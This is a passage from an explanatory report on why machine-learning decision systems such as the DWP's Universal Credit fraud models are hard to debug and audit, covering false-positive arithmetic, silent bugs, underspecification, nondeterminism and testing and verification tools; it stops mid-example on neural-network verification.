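# Debugging and Auditing Machine-Learning Decisions, and the Harm Done When They Cannot Be Checked

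## What a learned decision system is, and what debugging and auditing one involve

Many organisations use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a hospital appointment or a visit from an inspector. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote, and some is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples of past cases. Both kinds make mistakes, and the people affected have often had no way to show it. Debugging and auditing are the main ways to find these mistakes. Engineers debug a system to repair it, while auditors, who may work for the same organisation or for an outside body, examine it against a stated standard.

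For example, a benefits office might pay 100,000 people, know that some of the payments are wrong, and have enough staff to check only a fraction of them. It needs a way to choose which ones to check.

### One decision, built twice

The older method is a rule-based system, which is built by writing down what experienced staff look for. In Britain, the main causes of overpayment in Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, are undeclared earnings, partners and savings, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). An office could write a rule for each cause, flagging a claim if the claimant is self-employed and has reported no income for six months, if the claim is for a single person and another adult has registered at the address, or if bank records show savings above the limit. Staff can tell a claimant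 which rule flagged the claim, and the claimant can answer, for example, that the other adult is a lodger.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, has chosen claims for its largest checking programme, Targeted Case Review, in roughly this way, using what the National Audit Office calls "simple business rules" along with some random selection. Rules that people can read are not necessarily good at finding incorrect claims. In 2024–25, 20% of the claims reviewed were incorrect, compared with 24% in a random sample that the department checked for its annual statistics. The department says the two figures are hard to compare because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. That objection is fair, but it is still unclear how much the rules improve on random selection.

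To build the same thing as a learned model, the office starts from old cases. Suppose staff have already investigated 50,000 claims. For each one the office records some facts, called features, such as whether the claimant is self-employed and how often they moved house in the past year. It also records the answer, called the label: overpaid or not. Training means finding numbers that turn the features into something close to the labels. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With invented numbers:

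z = −4 + 1.2 × (1 if self-employed, otherwise 0) + 0.8 × (moves in the past year)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training procedure begins with arbitrary weights, scores the examples, measures how far the scores fall from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The weight of 0.8 for each move came from this procedure; nobody at the office chose it. A self-employed claimant who moved twice gets z = −1.2 and a risk score of 0.23. The same claimant with one move gets z = −2.0 and a score of 0.12. If the office reviews every claim that scores above 0.2, it will review this claimant with two moves but not with one.

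Anyone with a calculator can follow that model from start to finish, so it is readable (researchers say "interpretable"). The same 50,000 cases could also train a neural network with millions of weights, which nobody could follow that way. So "learned" and "unreadable" are different properties, although people often treat them as the same.

Before using the model, the office needs to know whether it works. Results on the training cases are a poor guide, because a model with enough weights can memorise them. Builders therefore hold back some cases, perhaps 10,000 of the 50,000, and score them only after training. They often summarise the result with the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random overpaid claim above a random correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A good result on held-out cases is evidence that the model works on similar claims, but it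 is much weaker evidence once the claims change, for example after a reform of the benefit. Such a change is called distribution shift.

The labels may also be unreliable, because they record what investigators concluded and exist only for claims that somebody thought worth investigating. Once a model picks which claims to investigate, its choices shape the next round of training data. Khatchadourian (2025), in *Challenges in Engineering Machine Learning (Software) Systems*, describes this loop in policing, where past data lead to more patrols in an area, the patrols make more arrests there, and the arrests go back into the data.

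The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a learned model since 2022 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable payments to people waiting for their first regular payment. Its features describe the claim, its labels come from the outcomes of earlier advances, and its output is a probability of fraud, according to the tool's official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. When a request scores above the cut-off, payment pauses and a caseworker reviews the evidence. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. Caseworkers also review a random sample of low-scoring requests so that the department can estimate what the model misses.

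The department is now testing a model that would help choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department told MPs in a written answer that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

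The same score, with the same error rate, could do very different amounts of harm depending on what happens to people after they are flagged. When a legitimate advance is flagged, the median delay is one day. In a Targeted Case Review, the claimant has two weeks to produce evidence and may have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline.

### How many flags are right

Suppose that 2,000 of the office's 100,000 claims are overpaid. The model flags 70% of the overpaid claims and 10% of the others.

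| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 9,800 | 11,200 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 88,200 | 88,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,200 flags, 1,400 (12.5%) are right. The other 9,800 are false positives, people whose payments were correct and who now have to prove it. The 600 overpaid claims the model missed are false negatives. Most flags are wrong mainly because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The share of overpaid claims in the whole pool is the base rate, and it matters as much as the quality of the model. If 24% of claims were overpaid, a model with the same two percentages would be right in 69% of its flags.

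Overall accuracy hides all this. The model sorts 89.6% of claims correctly, and a program that flagged nobody would score 98%.

A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer claims but misses more overpaid ones. Suppose it catches only 40% of the overpaid claims but flags just 2% of the rest. The office then has 2,760 flags, of which 29% are right, and it misses 1,200 overpaid claims instead of 600. To choose a cut-off, the office must decide how many blameless people it is willing to trouble for each overpayment it finds, and it can't get that answer from the training data.

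Comparisons with chance need the same care. If the office picked 11,200 claims at random, it would expect to find 224 overpaid ones, so the model does 6.25 times better than chance even though seven in eight of its flags are wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reports in its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that its advances model is 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at finding fraud. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flags would be right; if 10% were, about 29% would be. The assessment does not give the share of flags that were right. According to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), the department has since disclosed that caseworkers rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. But it withholds figures on how heavily it uses the model, and without the total number of flags,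 an outsider cannot calculate what share of them led to a rejection.

### Debugging, testing, verification and audit

Debugging means detecting a fault, finding its cause and repairing it. If a redesigned form puts weekly earnings into the field for monthly earnings, both versions of the benefits program keep running but flag the wrong people, which makes this a silent bug. In the rule-based version, a programmer who hears a complaint can trace the claim through the rules to the incorrect figure. In the learned version, the bad figures may also have been used in training and shifted every weight, which is one reason some engineers consider such faults unusually hard to find.

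Testing is the usual way to detect faults. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers, which come from a source called the test oracle. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts a function that calculates tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The tax code determines the correct deduction. A developer can describe the transcription task but can't specify the exact output for every recording, so the practical question is whether the function is good enough for its use. The benefits model's outputs are harder to check than transcripts, because finding out whether a claim was overpaid takes an investigation, while anyone who speaks the language can compare a transcript with the recording.

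Verification is stricter than testing, because it proves that a program meets a stated property on every allowed input. For the small model above, an engineer can prove that an extra house move never lowers the score by noting that its weight is positive. The proof covers even claimants whom no tester thought of. But no one could prove from the program alone that it flags only overpaid claims, because that depends on facts about the claimants that the program does not contain.

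Data scientists and software engineers do most of the debugging and testing, for the organisation that employs them or buys their product. Specialists may verify the system for the same organisations, usually where a failure would have very serious consequences. The work can also be split between firms. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), a paper by four British regulators, describes supply chains in which one company collects data, another labels them and a third trains the model, and it is unclear which of them is accountable.

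An audit can serve people outside the chain. It examines a system against a stated standard, and the choice of standard can change the verdict. DWP's fairness assessment, an audit by the system's own maker, used the standard that if the model refers one group more often than another, that group's referrals should also be correct more often. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct, and the department promised to retrain the model. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, with referrals about equally likely to be correct, which the department also treated as an inconsistency. An auditor who required only that referrals be correct equally often in each group would have failed the model on age and passed it on nationality.

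Outsiders have also examined the same department, including the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination in the handling of advances and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Researchers at York Law School have studied claimants' experiences of the reviews, in a project that the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes. How much an auditor can find depends partly on access, which ranges from black-box (sending inputs and seeing outputs) to white-box (inspecting the model's internals).

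### Why a decision may be impossible to check

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons people call a system a "black box". A company or state may keep the system secret. The person looking at it may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the calculation may be too large and complex for even an expert to follow, because of how machine learning works at scale.

Each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps much with complexity. The options there are to use a readable model instead or to rely on an after-the-fact explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces.

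The advances model is an example of secrecy. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields in its official record, including the model's name, its architecture and the description of its training data. DWP withheld them on the ground that such details could help fraudsters. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is also too complex to understand. It might be a short sum like the one above, or something its own builders cannot follow.

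Rule-based systems can suffer from the first two problems just as badly. An office can keep even three rules secret, and a claimant who cannot read code gains little from a printout of them. Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* notes that in decision software generally, including programs that purge voter rolls or choose taxpayers for audit, the algorithm or some of its inputs may be secret, or nobody may have described the process precisely.

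The data needed for a check may not exist, an obstacle that Burrell's distinction leaves out. DWP could test its model for disparities only on age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the claimants it flagged had answered the optional questions about the others. Full disclosure to a skilled reader would not have supplied the missing data. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

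### Five views of the problem

Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these difficulties matters most, and many of them would accept more than one of the following positions.

- Learned systems resist debugging by their nature, because faults can hide in the data and the fitted weights as well as in the code, a view that draws on the work of D. Sculley and colleagues at Google and of the engineer Zayd Enam.
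- Testing and sound engineering can close the gap, as Kästner suggests in observing that models may be "just one more type of unreliable component", which engineers have long known how to build around.
- Serious decisions should use only models that people can read, a position associated with Cynthia Rudin, who with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker put transparency ahead of other forms of fairness in criminal justice, as *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* recounts.
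- Institutions and secrecy cause the harm, not machine learning, as Joshua Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, where the black box is the work of "traditional power structures" and the technology itself remains understandable.
- Automated decisions are easier to examine than human ones, as Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue, because an investigator can rerun a program with one fact changed and cannot do that with an official's mind.

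## The view that learned systems resist debugging by their nature

Engineers at Google set out much of the case for this view in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They borrowed the term "technical debt", which programmers use for the extra work that rushed coding creates later. They argued that learned systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and additional ones of their own. The additional problems are hard to spot because they come from the way data shape the whole system, so nobody will find them by reading the code.

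Enam (2016), in *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, called machine learning "a fundamentally hard debugging problem". When an ordinary program fails, either the method or the code that carries it out is wrong. In a learned system, the data may also be at fault, or the type of model may be unable to represent the pattern. If each of these four things can go wrong in ten ways, there are 10,000 combinations instead of 100. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, since nobody searches the combinations blindly, and Enam notes that engineers also get extra clues, such as plots of the error during training. But the clues can mislead. Enam once watched a network's error repeatedly fall and then jump back up, which looked like a data problem, but the cause was code that had failed to shuffle the training examples. Each fix can also take hours or days to check, because the model has to train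 again.

Both pieces are about a decade old, and engineers have better tools now. Most of the causes they describe remain, though recent evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### No specification, and often no oracle

Learned systems often lack a test oracle because, as Sculley and colleagues explain, people need machine learning "in exactly those cases when the desired behavior cannot be effectively expressed" as program logic. If the benefits office could write down which facts on file make a claim overpaid, it would not need a system trained on 50,000 old cases.

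When a model gives probabilities, a single outcome isn't necessarily evidence of a bug. Suppose the office's model gives a claimant a risk score of 0.23 and an investigation finds that the payments were correct. The model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since about 77 in every 100 claimants with that score should turn out to be correctly paid. A tester needs results from many such claimants to detect a fault, so one claimant's complaint isn't enough.

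Even known bugs are hard to reproduce. In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) set out to collect real bugs on which researchers could test their tools. They could reproduce only about 5.3% of the bugs they reviewed from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects' own tests could confirm the repair for 13.3% of the GitHub bugs in the collection. Part of the reason may be that people write thin bug reports, a habit that could change.

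### Changing anything changes everything

The best-known idea in the Google paper is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A very small regression, fitted to four invented claims, can show it. Suppose the office wants to predict the size of an overpayment from two features.

| Claim | Moves in the past year | Opened a bank account (1 = yes) | Overpayment |
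|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | £100 |
| C | 2 | 1 | £200 |
| D | 3 | 1 | £300 |

Regression looks for the constant and the two weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Here it can fit the claims exactly:

overpayment = £0 + £100 × moves + £0 × account

Now the agency that supplies the address data stops counting moves and reports only whether a person moved at all. The first column becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, and the rest of the table stays as it was. After retraining, the best fit is:

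overpayment = £0 + £100 × moved + £150 × account

The weight on the altered feature has not changed, but the weight on the untouched one has risen from £0 to £150. The address column no longer separates claim B from claims C and D, and the bank column happens to do so. The model now predicts an overpayment of £150 for a claimant who did not move all year and opened an account, up from £0 under the old model. An engineer who looked into that prediction would probably start with the bank data, even though nothing is wrong with it.

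Leaving the old weights in place would not help, because the model would predict £100 for claim D instead of £300. In a rule-based system, editing the rule about addresses does not change the rule about bank accounts.

An example with four claims exaggerates the effect, and weights change less when features are nearly unrelated. But the same thing happens on a larger scale, and even an improvement can cause it. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that was fitted to a badly calibrated input from another team. When that team corrects the input, the model's outputs get worse.

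### Faults that raise no alarm

Silent bugs can be very simple. *torchtest2* (2026) lists some from programs built with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so examples got each other's answers. Another never reset its running total of the error. Such programs can run to the end and produce a model, and its builder may well conclude that the task is difficult. Of 28 reported bugs in one collection, 13 stopped the program with an error, nine were silent, and six turned out to be questions.

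More can go wrong when training is spread over many machines. *TTrace* (2025) sorts some of the silent bugs in such training by what fails. A machine may use outdated or wrongly scaled figures, or the machines may exchange results in the wrong order or with the wrong partners. In a classic case, the step that adds up the machines' partial results is missing, so each machine continues with only part of the sum.

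Some silent bugs are in the shared libraries that models are built on. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine types, including wrong outputs, models that change after being saved and reloaded, and results that differ between kinds of chip. Eight of the nine lack a general test oracle, so a tester has to work out the right answer case by case. The researchers found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, and 74% of the silent bugs had been there for more than three years.

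PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites models so that they run faster, has a similar record. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that silently wrong outputs from the compiler made up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority bug reports over a year, almost as many as crashes. Most of the 116 such bugs the researchers studied arose when the compiler translated individual operations, managed memory or recorded the model's sequence of steps. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. Five existing testing tools together caught 33.8% of the bugs the researchers tried them on.

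The software that runs finished language models has silent bugs of its own, and the wrong answers can look reasonable. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard test by nearly 30%. The faulty version set out its sums neatly when asked to total a takeaway order, but got $100 where a correct version got $29. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause. In 70 resolved cases, the causes were spread fairly evenly over the serving software, the definition of the model and the low-level calculation code. In about a fifth, small rounding errors had built up without anyone making a logical mistake.

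### Faults in the data and the labels

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a trained network can misbehave even when its code has no bugs. Unrepresentative training data or a badly chosen setting is enough to cause this.

Sculley and colleagues give examples of data problems that can affect a learned system. A system may log one feature incorrectly for three days, or a feature may exist in the training records but not in live use. They also imagine a shop that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model as a feature. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for older products get worse. A compiler can list all the code that depends on a given piece of code, but when Sculley and colleagues were writing, few tools could do the same for data.

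Errors in labels are worse in one respect, because the usual test doesn't detect them. If the benefits office's investigators were too quick to find fault with people who share a house, a model trained on their conclusions will repeat that mistake. The labels on the held-out cases contain the same mistake, so repeating it raises the model's score.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. Researchers call this a shortcut. It works on held-out images, which also have ink on them, but fails on a patient no doctor has examined yet.

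In the ink example, the wrong pattern fit the data better, so any well-trained model would probably learn it. D'Amour and colleagues were more concerned with underspecification, where several patterns fit the training data equally well. Suppose that in all the office's old cases, the people who moved house were exactly the people who opened a bank account. Then rules that assign £100 to a move, £100 to an account, or £50 to each all fit equally well, and no held-out case from the same records can separate them. The rules will give different results for the first claimant who opens an account without moving.

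The model that training produces may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary parts of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, changing arbitrary choices such as the seed. Ordinary test scores hardly changed, but scores on tests of particular behaviours, such as accuracy on images from a different type of camera, varied between runs.

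Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, show how large the effect can be in speech recognition. They trained the same system six times with different seeds and measured the share of words each run got wrong. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the first test did worst on the second. The seed also accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups. For gaps by age and gender, a design choice about compressing the audio mattered more than the seed.

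More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 460 hours of speech, the seed outweighed the design choice on 23 of 30 measures, and with 960 hours of more varied speech, on only six. Some underspecification therefore comes from a shortage of data, which an organisation could fix if it were willing to pay for more.

The decision a person receives can be a matter of luck. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, notes that when equally accurate models disagree about someone, the builder could just as well have chosen one that decided the case the other way. It is less clear how many people are in that position. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models for scoring prisoners' risk of reoffending agreed about individuals far more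 than in the theoretical worst case. An organisation would have to measure the disagreement for its own system.

### After release

A model trained on claimants' past behaviour goes out of date when they start to behave differently, but nobody announces that change, and the model keeps producing scores as before. By contrast, the government announces the changes in law that make a tax program out of date.

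The model may cause some of the change itself. Sculley and colleagues call it a "direct feedback loop" when a model shapes its own training data. They consider this the easier kind of loop because statisticians at least know how to study it, for instance by adding some random selection. In a hidden loop, separate systems affect each other through the outside world. In their example, a bug in one firm's stock-market model changes prices, which changes what a rival firm's model does. Something similar could happen to the benefits office if a council used a model to chase rent arrears. Tenants under pressure might move house, which would raise their fraud scores. An engineer who examined either system alone would find it working normally.

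### Randomness, and what an average hides

An engineer usually starts debugging a program by reproducing the fault. This can be difficult with language models, which normally choose each word partly at random. Users can turn off the randomness, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the answers from online services still vary. In the company's demonstration, which *The Unseen Variable* summarises, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers.

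According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the main cause is that the load on the server varies. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which affects the rounding. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible when the model is nearly certain of the next word and significant when the word's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

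This particular difficulty can be fixed, but the fix slows the system down. After Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the first version.

A model's answers can be repeatable and still inconsistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked four language models to pick the stronger of two résumés. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

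A single accuracy figure hides how inconsistently a model answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, which differ in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each.

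If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only on some tries. An engineer would have to look for two kinds of fault, and the 97% accuracy figure does not reveal either. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any.

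These failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. People also made mistakes, with a single person answering the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. But people and models struggled with different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always solved, while counting objects, which people found easy, was among the models' weakest tasks. Testers who try the inputs that look hard to them may therefore miss the models' failures.

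### How many of the faults researchers have tackled

In *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared the faults developers encounter with the faults researchers work on. They collected 486 papers from leading conferences and journals and kept the 96 that dealt with debugging learned systems and tested their methods on real faults. They then matched each of these papers to the fault types that Humbatova and colleagues had identified from GitHub and a programmers' question site, and from interviews with 20 developers and researchers.

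Of the fault types, 48% had at least one paper addressing them and 46.9% had none. The remainder are types that researchers had worked on but the original list lacked. The gap is wider when the faults are weighted by how often they come up. No surveyed technique addressed the faults behind 52.6% of the GitHub issues or 70.3% of the problems that developers raised in the interviews.

The survey is good evidence that researchers have neglected much of what troubles developers, particularly the preparation of data, but weaker evidence that those troubles are inherent in learning from data. It relies on issues and interviews that Humbatova and colleagues gathered in 2019, so it shows the problems of that time. A fault that no paper addresses may also be dull and not especially difficult. The neglected types include data in the wrong format, models too big for the available memory, and references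 to saved files that no longer exist, and some of these stop the program at once.

### Ordinary software is opaque and buggy too

Critics of this view can point out that no one person can understand a large conventional program either. Sculley and colleagues themselves mention Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes. The apparent cause was obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed, a fault that does not involve learning from data.

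Much of the evidence for silent bugs also supports the critics. People wrote the PyTorch library, its compiler and the serving software by hand. *torchtest2* concludes that most real silent bugs are in the code around the model. Humbatova and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 bug reports and fixes from projects that use machine learning, and found that 97 were about general programming mistakes. The lack of an oracle, too, often comes from the task rather than from the use of a learned model. The benefits office would need an investigation to tell whether a hand-written rule had flagged the right person, just as it does with a learned model.

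Even allowing for this objection, faults in code and faults in learned behaviour differ in what happens once someone notices them. In about half the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, developers compared the faulty software with a version they trusted. They could follow the two calculations until they diverged, and then correct the code. A fraud score has no trusted version to compare with, and the model has no line where somebody wrote the mistake. Morovati and colleagues consider it "hardly possible" for people to debug behaviour that a network stores in its weights. Engineers can change the data or the settings and train again, but entanglement means that other outputs will change too, and a new seed may produce a model that differs in unintended ways. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a related argument by Cooper, Frankle and De Sa that one machine-learning program yields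 a distribution of outcomes.

This is a difference of degree, because an edit to a large conventional program can also break a distant part of it. Programmers limit the damage by dividing the program into parts that affect each other only in agreed ways. A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so that defence is much weaker inside it.

The Department for Work and Pensions faces this problem with its advances model, which it promised to retrain because of the referrals of older claimants. After retraining, the department will need to measure the results again for every group, including non-UK nationals.

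## The view that testing and engineering can close the gap

Engineers who hold this view accept that learned models fail in unfamiliar ways. But engineers have always had to build dependable systems out of parts that sometimes fail, and Kästner treats a model as one more unreliable part. A benefits office that knows its model wrongly flags 10% of correct claims can plan around that, for example by still paying people while a caseworker checks. The model can be imperfect as long as the office knows the error rate and notices when it changes.

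### Testing without an answer key

The easiest test comes before training. In data validation, an engineer writes down what each column of data should look like, and a program compares every new delivery with that description. The office might require that monthly earnings are never negative, are missing from fewer than 2% of records, and have a median within 10% of last month's. In the earlier example of weekly earnings in the monthly field, each figure looks plausible by itself, so a rule about single records would miss the error. But the median falls by about three quarters, so the program stops the delivery the same night. Data validation does not catch labels that are well formed but wrong, such as those of an investigator who was too quick to find fault.

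Testers check subgroups separately because a model's error rate can be much higher for one group than it is overall. The office's model wrongly flags 10% of correctly paid claimants. Suppose the held-out cases include 400 correctly paid people who share a house, and the model flags 80 of them, or 20%. With 400 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the gap is almost certainly real. If there were only 40 such people and the model flagged eight, the margin would be about 12 points, and the tester could not rule out that the group's true rate was the same 10% as overall. Small groups are common once testers combine characteristics. Ten age bands, two sexes and 20 regions make 400 groups, with an average of only 25 of the office's 10,000 held-out cases in each.

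Metamorphic tests don't need a test oracle, a source of correct answers, because they check a relation between two outputs. For instance, a lower income should never reduce a benefit. A tester takes a claim with monthly earnings of £900, records that the program awards £420, changes the earnings to £800 and runs it again. If the award is now £390, something is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know what the household should get. A computer can repeat this for every claim on file. The same method works on risk scores, which should not change when the office processes the claims in a different order.

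One such test in *torchtest2* replaces one item in a batch with a copy of another and checks whether the model's outputs for the remaining items stay the same. They changed in GCViT, an image classifier from a widely used library, because a line of code matched information from one picture with parts of another. The prediction for a picture therefore depended on which others were in its batch. Error or accuracy curves would not have shown this, and the test did not require the correct label for any picture.

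Passing such tests proves little, since a model that gives every claimant the same score would pass them all. Someone also has to be sure that the relation being tested is true. That is clear enough for income and benefits, but people could reasonably disagree about whether an extra house move should ever lower a fraud score.

### From a bad output back to its cause

When a tester finds a bad output, a few training examples may be the cause. The direct way to find them is to leave out one example at a time, train again and see how the output changes. Suppose a very simple model predicts how much a claimant with a lodger was overpaid by averaging three similar past cases, of £0, £0 and £600, which gives £200. Without the third case the prediction falls to £0, and without either of the others it rises to £300. The third case changes the prediction most, so the office rereads that file and may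 find that an investigator mistook a lodger for a partner. If so, it corrects the label and trains the model again.

For a neural network trained on 50,000 examples, that would take 50,000 training runs. Engineers instead estimate each example's effect from how strongly it pulls on the weights, which is much faster but less reliable for large networks. (Feature attribution divides credit among the facts about the claimant, not among past cases.) Tracing works best when a few bad examples caused the error. If most of the investigators were too harsh on people who share a house, thousands of labels would each contribute slightly and none would stand out.

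Monitoring continues the testing after release. Each week, the office records the distribution of each feature and the share of claims the model flags. If that share jumps from its usual 11% to 16%, either the claimants or the data have changed, and an engineer can start investigating the same day.

Checking whether the flags are still right takes much longer, because it requires investigations. The office can review a random sample of unflagged claims, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its advances model, but the sample has to be large. In the example from the first section, 600 of 88,800 unflagged claims were overpaid. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about seven overpaid claims, too few to show whether the model had become slightly worse.

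### Tools that catch silent bugs

Researchers have been automating the search for bugs in training programs for some years. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presented an early debugger that checks during training whether a network violates certain properties. Later tools compare the program with something the engineer already trusts.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that records what happens inside training programs known to work, infers rules that always held in them, and checks new runs against those rules. During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, copies of the same weights on different chips drifted apart while the error curve looked normal. Jiang and colleagues report that the team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it. A rule that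 these copies must stay equal would catch such a fault early.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced, and it detected 18. It needed only one training step, while existing methods caught two of the errors, according to the University of Michigan (2025), where the researchers work. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

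*TTrace* looks for bugs in training that is spread over many chips. It runs one training step of a small version of the model on a single chip, where mistakes are less likely, and compares the intermediate results with those of the many-chip version. Rounding makes the two differ slightly even when there is no bug. To estimate how much difference rounding alone can cause, the tool runs the single-chip version twice, the second time with inputs altered by about one rounding error. It then locates the bug by giving each part of the model the same fresh inputs in both versions, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next. In one example, an engineer who watched only the error curve would have waited 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to see a 3% discrepancy. The tool detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program.

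Both tools need a trusted run for comparison, which a programmer writing a new model doesn't have. *torchtest2* needs only the model and one batch of data, and its 18 checks usually take about a second. Its developer planted silent bugs in 191 models of types new to the tool. The tool detected 78% of them, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training and 40% for an older set of checks.

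Real bugs gave a very different result. Only three of the nine silent bugs in the collection described earlier, and three of the 18 errors published by TrainCheck's developers, were of a kind the tool could detect. Most of the others were in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the supply of data or the links between chips. The tool's developer could recreate five of the detectable bugs, and the tool flagged all of them. The gap between the two results suggests that planted bugs are a poor guide to how many real ones a tool will catch, because developers tend to plant the kinds they have thought of.

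*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that engineers at Amazon built to check that surrounding code. It checks every stage, from the training data to the finished model that users reach, against a reference that does not come from the code under test. For example, before loading a saved model, the system fills every weight with an invalid value, so any weight that the loader skips is obvious. It also runs a training step at a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and then checks that the exported weights are identical to the originals. In two months, using three training programs and five language models, the engineers found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, but the number they missed is unknown.

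These results weaken the claim that engineering can't catch silent bugs. But the tools only show that the training ran as its programmers intended, so a fraud model trained on biased labels with correct code would pass every check.

### Proving something about a neural network

To verify a neural network, an engineer first states a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the benefits office, a property might be that every claimant who earns less than £1,000 a month and has not moved house gets a score below 0.2. There are too many such claimants to test one by one, so a program called a verifier tries to prove the property by calculating with whole ranges of inputs, a method called bound propagation.

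Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

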